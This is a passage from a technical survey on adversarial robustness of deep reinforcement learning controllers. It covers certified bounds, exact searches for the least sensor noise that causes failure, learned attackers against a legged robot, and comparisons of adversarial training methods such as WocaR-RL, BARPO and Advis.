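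The $\ell_1$ formula printed in *ReCePS* is also wrong, because it implies that an attacker with a budget of zero can move 32% of the probability. Li and colleagues give the correct expression, $2\Phi(\epsilon/2\sigma) - 1$.

### The original policy has no such guarantee

These certificates all apply only to the policy with noise added, not the original one. Suppose a controller works perfectly except in one extremely narrow range of readings, where it steers off the road. Random noise almost never moves a reading into that range, so the smoothed controller can have an excellent certificate. Without the noise, an attacker can push the readings into that range and cause a crash every time. An operator who wants the guarantee has to keep the noise on and accept any loss of performance.

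For a policy without added noise, one option is to prove that no allowed perturbation can change its action. If this holds at every step, the attack can't change the return. Sun and colleagues tested a BankHeist agent for which such proofs covered more than 98% of actions at a budget of 1/255 per pixel. None of their attacks noticeably reduced its score. But changing the remaining actions could still lower the return, so the proofs don't give a useful bound on it.

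Oikarinen and colleagues propose an estimate called Greedy Worst-Case Reward for victims with discrete actions. At each step, they bound the network's output over all allowed observations, list every action that could have the highest output, and take the one that the policy rates lowest. This requires no attack and takes time proportional to the length of the episode. The estimate can be too low because the bounds may include actions that no perturbation can cause, or too high because the action that looks worst now may prevent a much worse outcome later, as in the earlier trap example.

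Another approach learns functions that give upper and lower bounds on the expected return. In *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales* (2023), the certified bounds closely enclosed the simulated returns on CartPole and a second control task, B1.

### Finding the least noise that causes a failure

An exact search is possible for small systems with discrete actions. Krish and colleagues (2023) look for the smallest observation noise that can lead a controller into an unsafe state in *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*. They measure the size of a trajectory's noise by the largest perturbation at any step, as a percentage of each sensor's range.

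The search builds a tree in which each node is a state and each branch is an action. To find how much noise each action requires, it uses a neural network verifier, a program that proves what a network can output for a given range of inputs. The verifier returns only yes or no for a given amount of noise, so the search narrows down the amount by repeated halving, to within 0.01% of the range. It always extends the path that needs the least noise so far.

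Suppose the controller normally turns left and stays safe, but noise of 0.4% makes it turn right.

1. The search first follows the undisturbed path to the end and finds no crash.
2. It then tries the right turn at 0.4%. A crash on that path would require 0.9% at the next step, so the search sets it aside.
3. Back on the left path, noise of 0.6% at the second step causes a crash. The search stops, because every unexplored path needs at least 0.6%.

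The result guarantees that no smaller noise can cause a failure from that starting state within the chosen number of steps, up to the verifier's tolerance. If the tester stops early, the noise level reached so far is still a lower bound. The method needs a simulator that reproduces the environment exactly.

| System | Task | Actions | Least noise found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Avoid another aircraft | 5 | 0.6% |
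| Dubins Rejoin | Fly in formation | 16 | 7.2% |
| CartPole | Balance a pole | 2 | 1.6% |
| Lunar Lander | Land on a pad | 4 | 0.1% |

For ACAS Xu, 0.6% corresponds to an error of about 385 feet in the distance to the other aircraft. Each figure is the lowest over a sample of starting states, so an untested state could need a smaller perturbation. Choosing the starting states with a statistical model reduced the number of searches for ACAS Xu from an average of more than 200 to about 110, but it found a minimum of 0.65% instead of the true minimum of 0.63%.

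The running time depends on how many branches the search has to open. CartPole, with two actions and a limit of 15 steps, has 32,768 possible action sequences, while Dubins Rejoin, with 16 actions, would have about $10^{18}$ of that length. Each new branch also takes up to about 14 runs of the verifier if the halving starts from the sensor's full range. The search rarely needs every branch, but it cannot handle long episodes or continuous actions. When Krish and colleagues replayed the attacks found for Dubins Rejoin on a version with continuous controls, the aircraft came closer together but never collided.

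Knowing the exact answer lets researchers measure how far other attacks are from the optimum. Krish and colleagues ran three of these attacks 50 times on CartPole, from starting points where the true minimum was 1.6%.

| Attack | Least noise for any success | Noise for success every time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| SA-RL, trained adversary | 1.65% | 2.5% |
| Critical point | 13.2% | 18.5% |
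| Strategically timed | 14.7% | 23.9% |

SA-RL came within 3% of the minimum at its best, while the timed attack needed nine times as much noise. A tester who tried only the timed attack at 10% would have seen no failures. The comparison is partly unfair to the two weaker attacks because they aim to perturb few steps. But they perturbed about eight of the 15 steps, and some of the exact attacks needed only six. SA-RL's success may not extend to larger problems. Each CartPole observation has only four numbers, and SA-RL barely affected most Atari agents in Sun and colleagues' tests.

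### Least noise and lowest return

The exact search finds the smallest budget that can cause a given failure, while most attacks in the literature look for the lowest return within a given budget, so the two can find different trajectories. Suppose noise of 1% can make a robot touch a boundary, which counts as unsafe but lowers the return by 10 points, and noise of 2% can make it fall, which lowers the return by 900. The exact search would find the first trajectory, but an attacker with a budget of 2% would choose the second. If noise of 0.5% could reduce the return by 500 points by making the robot stand still, the exact search would exclude that trajectory because the robot stays safe.

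The same tree could be used to find the lowest-return path under a fixed budget, after removing every branch that needs more noise than the budget allows. This search could not stop at the first failure, which is the original search's main way of saving computation, because any remaining path might have the lowest return. It would also work only for per-step budgets, unless each branch recorded the remaining budget.

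## What the attacks show about policies and robust training

A successful attack produces a specific sequence of perturbations that makes the policy fail. Engineers can replay the sequence, look for the cause and retrain the policy. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied this process to controllers for the four-legged robot ANYmal. One had been used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in underground environments, and rarely failed in practice.

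### Making a walking robot fall

The attacker is a neural network that learns by reinforcement learning and, like SA-RL's adversary, doesn't need the controller's weights. Every 0.02 seconds, it can choose:

- the speed command, up to 0.5 m/s in each horizontal direction and 0.5 radians per second of turning;
- an error of up to 3° in the robot's estimate of its own roll, pitch and yaw;
- forces of up to 15 N on the feet, about the weight of a 1.5 kg object.

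Each input can change by at most a tenth of its maximum per step, so an orientation error takes 0.2 seconds to grow from 0 to 3°. Shi and colleagues also penalised large weights in the attacker's network, because without the penalty the attacker jumped between extreme values, which real sensor errors seldom do. They based the 3° limit on measurements of the robot walking on flat indoor ground, where its orientation estimate was wrong by almost 3° at worst.

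In simulation, the attacker made the robot fall under the competition controller when it could use any two of the three inputs (commands, sensor errors and pushes), but not when it could use only one. Testing each input separately would therefore have missed these falls.

A simpler controller allowed a comparison between the learned attacker and four standard tests. The robot walked forwards at 0.4 m/s in simulation while the attacker pushed its body with up to 100 N along each horizontal axis. The standard tests used a constant random push, random pushes every two seconds, pushes of maximum strength in random directions, and a single 0.2-second impact. None caused a fall in 1,000 trials, whereas the learned attacker made the robot fall every time. With no falls in 1,000 trials, the true failure rate under a random test is probably below 0.3%, but this is weak evidence of how the robot would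 handle a sequence of pushes chosen to make it fall.

People also struggled to find the weakness. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with joysticks, and three succeeded. Their successful attempts took between 4.0 and 11.5 seconds on average. A learned attacker took 1.4 seconds, even though it could change its output only five times a second and couldn't observe the robot's joints.

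The attacker loses a point for every step that the robot stays up, and earns bonuses for tilting the body, shaking it and driving the motors past their torque limits. When Shi and colleagues instead used the negative of the controller's reward, the attacker never made the robot fall. It made the robot follow its commands badly and use more torque, because a fall earns 0 while bad walking keeps collecting penalties. If bad walking earned −0.5 per step, for example, 500 more steps would lower the return by 250 points, while a fall would add no penalty. The trajectory with the lowest return can therefore be less dangerous than one with a higher return, so a tester who cares about falls has to include them in the objective.

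On the real robot, the attacker used only false commands and orientation errors, because nobody could reproduce the simulated forces accurately. As in simulation, the competition controller lost its balance with orientation errors of up to 3° and stayed upright when the same attack was scaled down to 2°. An early stop prevented damage when it lost its balance. The hardware evidence consists of demonstrations like these, without measured failure rates.

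### After retraining

Shi and colleagues then continued to train the competition controller in simulation, with a 5% chance of using the learned attacker instead of random disturbances. They kept the share low because too many attacks can make a controller overcautious. New attackers trained against the updated controller failed to make the robot fall, either in simulation or on the real robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. With the updated controller, the real robot also kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where it had quickly fallen out of balance with the original. The extra training changed the average error in following speed commands by less than 0.01 m/s on four kinds of terrain.

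Retraining can also leave a weakness unfixed. In an experiment with the simpler controller, the first attacker could push sideways in only one direction. After the controller learned to resist those pushes, a second attacker that could push either way toppled it again, mainly with pushes from the other side.

Training with random disturbances didn't fully protect a controller from attacks either. Roboticists often use domain randomisation, which varies forces, friction and sensor noise in simulation so that a controller copes with the real world. A controller trained with random pushes of up to 100 N could withstand stronger attacks than one trained without them, but a learned attacker with the same 100 N limit still defeated it.

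### Training the policy and the adversary in turns

The natural next step is to repeat the cycle of attack and retraining throughout training. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* introduced this scheme as Alternating Training with Learned Adversaries (ATLA):

1. Freeze the policy and run it with an SA-RL adversary.
2. Give the adversary the negative of the policy's reward, and update it for a while.
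3. Freeze the adversary and run the policy under its perturbations.
4. Update the policy to earn more reward in these attacked episodes.
5. Return to step 1, because the adversary now faces a different policy.

PA-ATLA follows the same steps with a PA-AD adversary. PA-AD needs the victim's weights, which the trainer already has.

Both versions need extra episodes to train the adversary, and the policy may learn to resist only that adversary's attacks. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022), Liang, Sun and colleagues found that a two-legged robot trained with PA-ATLA had learned to hop on one leg. It earned a high reward under attack, but they suspected that it had overfitted to the attacker used in training.

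### Estimating the worst case without an adversary

Liang and colleagues' own method, WocaR-RL, trains no adversary. It learns a second critic, $\underline{Q}$, which estimates the return under continued attack:

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{\text{adv}}(s')} \underline{Q}(s',a')\Big].$$

Here $A_{\text{adv}}(s')$ contains every action that an allowed false observation could make the policy take in state $s'$. In the earlier trap example, action $y$ has a value of 10 under the ordinary critic but −18 under $\underline{Q}$, so a policy that also learns from $\underline{Q}$ will tend to avoid $y$.

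The method finds $A_{\text{adv}}$ by calculating lower and upper bounds on the policy network's outputs, layer by layer, for all observations within the budget. These bounds may include actions that none of those observations can cause. In the earlier example of two motors that share one sensor, no false reading could raise both commands, but separate bounds on each command would include that case. If $\underline{Q}$ is calculated exactly, it therefore never overestimates the worst-case return, but it may underestimate it. The neural network that approximates $\underline{Q}$ could still overestimate that return.

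WocaR-RL uses $\underline{Q}$ to reward the policy for choosing actions with a high worst-case value and to penalise it for changing its action when the observation changes slightly. The penalty is larger in states where a wrong action would be disastrous. The penalty alone can't fix a dangerous plan. For example, if one route home passes beside a bomb, even a tiny steering error could be fatal, so the agent has to learn to take a different route.

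On the Walker robot, Liang and colleagues report 20% more reward than PA-ATLA under the strongest attack, with about half the training samples and half the running time. Their robot lowered its body instead of hopping, which looks like a more general way to stay stable.

### Training for perturbed actions

Nie and colleagues used the adversary-aware critic described earlier to train policies against action attacks. Unlike $\underline{Q}$, this critic needs no bounds on the policy network, because the attacker changes the action directly. The policy learns from a weighted average of the adversary-aware critic and the ordinary one, with weights between 0.4 and 0.6.

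The two critics' gradients sometimes push the policy's parameters in opposing directions. The TD3 version of the method removes the conflicting part of each gradient before averaging them. Suppose the ordinary critic's gradient is (1, 0) and the adversary-aware critic's is (−1, 1). Their plain average, (0, 0.5), does not improve the ordinary return. Removing the conflicting parts gives (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and their average, (0.25, 0.75), improves both objectives. On Hopper, this step raised the unattacked return from 3,073 to 3,618 and the return under the strongest attack from 812 to 914.

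In all seven combinations of robot and training method in the main tests, the new policies earned more than ordinary ones, both without an attack and under the strongest one. On Ant, the TD3 policy's return rose from 5,548 to 6,228 without an attack and from 719 to 2,853 with one. On the same robot, an older method that trains the policy alongside an action adversary produced returns of only 705 without an attack and 56 with one.

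A higher return under attack doesn't always mean a less vulnerable policy. On HalfCheetah, the new TD3 policy earned 12,088 undisturbed and 3,228 under attack, compared with 9,745 and 2,941 for ordinary TD3. The attack removed about 73% of the new policy's return and 70% of ordinary TD3's, so the new policy earned more under attack because it ran better, not because it resisted perturbations better. The strongest attack in these tests used the same kind of critic as the training, although Nie and colleagues fitted a new critic to each policy.

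### Why adversarial training can lower the ordinary return

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* compares several ways to train a PPO policy against observation attacks. The table gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return under any of six attacks, with that attack's name in brackets. The per-step budgets, next to the robots' names, match those in the PA-AD experiments. The researchers trained 17 agents with each method and reported the median agent.

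| Training | Hopper, 0.075 | Walker2d, 0.05 | HalfCheetah, 0.15 | Ant, 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,081 → 79 (SA-RL) | 4,662 → 336 (PA-AD) | 5,048 → −213 (SA-RL) | 5,381 → −3,107 (PA-AD) |
| Return-minimising adversary | 2,101 → 1,001 (robust critic) | 2,095 → 1,270 (SA-RL) | 1,412 → 1,079 (SA-RL) | 1,709 → 1,648 (SA-RL) |
| Consistency penalty | 3,518 → 1,286 (PA-AD) | 4,875 → 997 (PA-AD) | 4,780 → 1,443 (SA-RL) | 5,367 → 2,355 (PA-AD) |
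| RADIAL | 3,254 → 993 (SA-RL) | 2,531 → 426 (SA-RL) | 4,739 → 1,327 (robust critic) | 4,358 → 2,364 (SA-RL) |
| WocaR-RL | 3,629 → 1,171 (robust critic) | 4,226 → 1,064 (PA-AD) | 4,723 → 2,270 (SA-RL) | 4,069 → 1,830 (PA-AD) |
| BARPO | 3,684 → 1,340 (robust critic) | 4,732 → 2,699 (PA-AD) | 4,837 → 3,181 (PA-AD) | 5,024 → 2,825 (PA-AD) |

The consistency penalty, from Zhang and colleagues, discourages the policy from changing its action when the observation changes slightly. RADIAL, from Oikarinen and colleagues, uses bounds on the network's outputs to train against the worst action probabilities that an attack could cause.

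Training against an adversary that minimises the return made policies much less vulnerable, but it cut their ordinary return by between 32% and 72%. On Ant, the policy trained this way lost only 4% of its return under attack, while BARPO lost 44%. However, BARPO's return under attack was still much higher, at 2,825 compared with 1,648. Ranking policies by the percentage of return they lose can therefore put a poor policy first.

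The paper attributes the low returns to the shape of the training problem, which can leave adversarial training stuck at a poor policy. Suppose gradual improvement passes through three policies that earn 2,000, 3,500 and 5,000 without an attack, and 1,800, 500 and 4,000 under the strongest attack. Ordinary training reaches the third policy, but adversarial training stops at the first because the second earns less under attack. In a very small environment, about a third of starting policies got stuck at a poor solution this way.

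A weaker attack could leave the three policies with returns of 1,900, 2,500 and 4,500, so that each step would again look like an improvement. BARPO uses a weaker adversary which, like MAD, changes the victim's action probabilities as much as possible without trying to minimise the return. It also trains the policy on ordinary episodes. Even without those episodes, training with the weaker adversary gave an unattacked return 75% to 156% higher than training with the return-minimising one. It also raised the lowest return under attack, by 4% on Hopper and 209% on HalfCheetah.

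The paper offers a theorem in support of the weaker adversary. The theorem shows that an attack which descends on the return does damage at least in proportion to how much it changes the action probabilities, but this doesn't imply that an attack which maximises the change does much damage. MAD is such an attack, and it left ordinary PPO with 4,507 points on Walker2d, almost its full return. BARPO's results are better evidence for it than the theorem is.

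In theory, return and robustness don't conflict if no allowed perturbation changes which action is best. The best ordinary policy can then also be fully robust, and the losses in the table come from the difficulty of finding it. With a larger budget, perturbations can hide information that the policy needs, as in the three-state example of Zhang and colleagues, and better training can't remove the conflict that results.

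### Keeping the task solvable

Schott and colleagues limit the size of each perturbation instead of changing the attacker's objective. A fixed size is hard to choose, as their example of the narrow bridge showed. Their rule requires every attack to leave a fraction $\alpha$ of what is at stake within reach:

$$Q_{\text{attack}} \ge Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,(Q_{\text{clean}} - Q_{\text{worst}}).$$

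These are the returns the best policy for each situation could achieve. If the best achievable return is 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst attack, then $\alpha = 0.6$ allows only attacks that leave a return of at least 68 achievable. Only small perturbations meet this condition on the bridge, but large ones can meet it in open country.

These returns are unknown for a complex robot, so Schott and colleagues train a critic to predict the return of a slightly older copy of the policy for each perturbation size. At each step they test 40 sizes, find the largest that satisfies the rule, and draw the actual size at random, usually below this limit.

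The experiments used HalfCheetah and started from a trained SAC policy. Policies trained with one fixed perturbation size did well against that size, but not against much smaller or larger ones. Training with random sizes gave broader protection. The new method with $\alpha = 0.6$ earned a higher return than random sizes did, both without an attack and at every perturbation size tested. The main results cover one robot, three training seeds and a one-step gradient attack, so they leave open how these policies would perform against SA-RL or PA-AD.

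### Reusing ordinary episodes

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* introduces Advis, which estimates the return under attack by reweighting episodes from ordinary training. It needs neither an adversary nor a second critic.

Suppose an episode contains two good decisions, which the policy made with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7. If an attack could lower these to 0.6 and 0.5, the episode's probability would be multiplied by (0.6/0.8) × (0.5/0.7), or about 0.54. A return of 100 then counts as about 54. For bad decisions, Advis uses the highest probability that an attack could cause, so bad episodes count for more. The probabilities under attack come from bounds on the network's outputs, as in WocaR-RL.

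The estimate becomes unreliable over long episodes because the factors multiply. If each of 1,000 decisions becomes 1% less likely, the weight falls to 0.00004, and the estimate depends on a handful of episodes. Advis therefore uses short windows and increases the attack budget gradually during training. The estimate also isn't exactly the return of any one policy, because the method picks the worst probability separately for each recorded action, and these probabilities need not add up to 1.

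Each policy faced 2,328 learned attackers: 1,296 from PA-AD, 600 from SA-RL and 432 robust critics. Advis had the highest worst-case return on all three robots. On Walker2d its return fell from 4,627 without an attack to 2,155 under the strongest one, while PA-ATLA's fell from 5,781 to 1,624 and the consistency penalty's from 6,129 to 401. On Hopper its worst-case return was 1,569, but its return without an attack, 2,600, was the lowest of the six methods. On HalfCheetah its worst-case return was only slightly higher than RADIAL's, at 4,111 against 4,028.

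WocaR-RL did very badly in these tests, with its return on HalfCheetah falling from 5,666 to −89. In the table above, its worst-case return on that robot was second only to BARPO's. However, the Advis experiments ran WocaR-RL and both versions of ATLA without their usual consistency penalty, to isolate each method's main idea. The contrast suggests that this penalty provides much of WocaR-RL's protection, though the number of attackers and other training details also differed.

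Advis took about 1.4 times as long to train as ordinary PPO when it used similar batch sizes. WocaR-RL and the SA-RL version of ATLA both took about 2.1 times as long, and PA-ATLA took 3.9 times as long. WocaR-RL therefore had a speed advantage over PA-ATLA, but not over the SA-RL version of ATLA.

Software mistakes complicate all such comparisons. New methods often build on the code of older ones, and the Advis paper reports that an error in the consistency penalty's inner search carried over into all the later codebases. It also reports that the published WocaR-RL code omits the weights for dangerous states.

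### Filters between the sensors and the policy

Another kind of defence filters the policy's observations and leaves the policy unchanged. Mohan and colleagues used their library RoAd-RL to test such filters on a lunar lander and a highway driving task, in 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence. They averaged each agent's return over budgets from 0 to 0.05 and divided that average by the agent's return without attack or defence, so a score of 1 means no loss.

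A moving average over the last three observations was the most reliable filter on the lander, where it raised the SAC agent's score under PGD from 0.59 to 0.75. But on the highway, the same filter lowered the SAC agent's score from 1.00 to 0.53, perhaps because averaged positions lag behind a fast-moving car. A detector that replaced suspicious observations with older ones did more harm than the attacks. Under FGSM, it lowered the DQN agent's score on the lander from 0.79 to −2.02.

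The attacks in these tests target the policy alone, so the results probably overstate how well the moving-average filter protects it. Averaging three observations reduces a perturbation that keeps changing sign, but one that stays constant for three steps passes through at full strength, which an attacker who knew about the filter could exploit.

The PPO agent on the highway scored exactly 1.000 under every attack with every defence. A policy that always chose the same action would also get this score, so the agent may hardly use its observations.

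### From an attack to a deployed system

A successful attack shows that a damaging sequence exists within the budget, but not how often a real fault would produce one. Most of the attacks in the table use the victim's weights to find such a sequence, whereas sensor faults don't depend on those weights. Norm budgets also fit real faults poorly. A limit of 0.15 on each of Ant's 111 readings allows coordinated errors in all of them but excludes a single sensor stuck at a badly wrong value. A policy could therefore withstand these attacks but fail when one sensor breaks, or run for years without trouble despite being vulnerable to them.

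Shi and colleagues narrowed this gap by choosing their inputs and limits from field experience. For example, they didn't perturb the joint sensors, because modern ones make negligible errors. An optimiser still set the timing of the perturbations, and random errors of the same size would seldom combine so harmfully. But real errors aren't independent random noise either. The robot's orientation estimate gets worse on slippery ground and after a push, when accuracy matters most, so faults like these lie somewhere between random noise and a deliberate attack.

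Robustness to one attack may not carry over to another. In the experiments behind the table, SA-RL and PA-AD were each the strongest attack in 10 of the 24 cases, and the robust critic was the strongest in the other four. On Walker2d, the policy with the consistency penalty scored 3,356 points under SA-RL but 997 under PA-AD. On the same robot, RADIAL scored lower under SA-RL (426) than under PA-AD (1,353).

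Even a single type of attack needs new settings for each policy. The Advis paper trained 432 PA-AD attackers with different settings against each of six defences and compared the strongest 5% for each defence. Their settings overlapped little between defences, so a tester who reuses the settings that broke an earlier policy may overestimate the next policy's robustness. Averaging over many attackers can also hide catastrophic failures. In one comparison, the policy with the best average still failed catastrophically under a few attackers, while another policy had no such failures.

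Random noise is still not an adequate test. On Ant, it lowered the ordinary PPO policy's return only from 5,381 to 5,329. With the same budget, MAD lowered it to 1,768, and MAD needs no training, only a short gradient search at each step. On HalfCheetah, the return was 4,463 under random noise and 918 under MAD. An engineer can run a MAD test in minutes, and a policy that fails it has a weakness worth investigating, whether or not an attacker would exploit it.

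MAD can still miss a weakness that the robust critic finds, as it did on Walker2d, so it makes sense to try both before training hundreds of adversaries. The full comparison in the Advis paper took about 8,300 CPU-hours for each robot.
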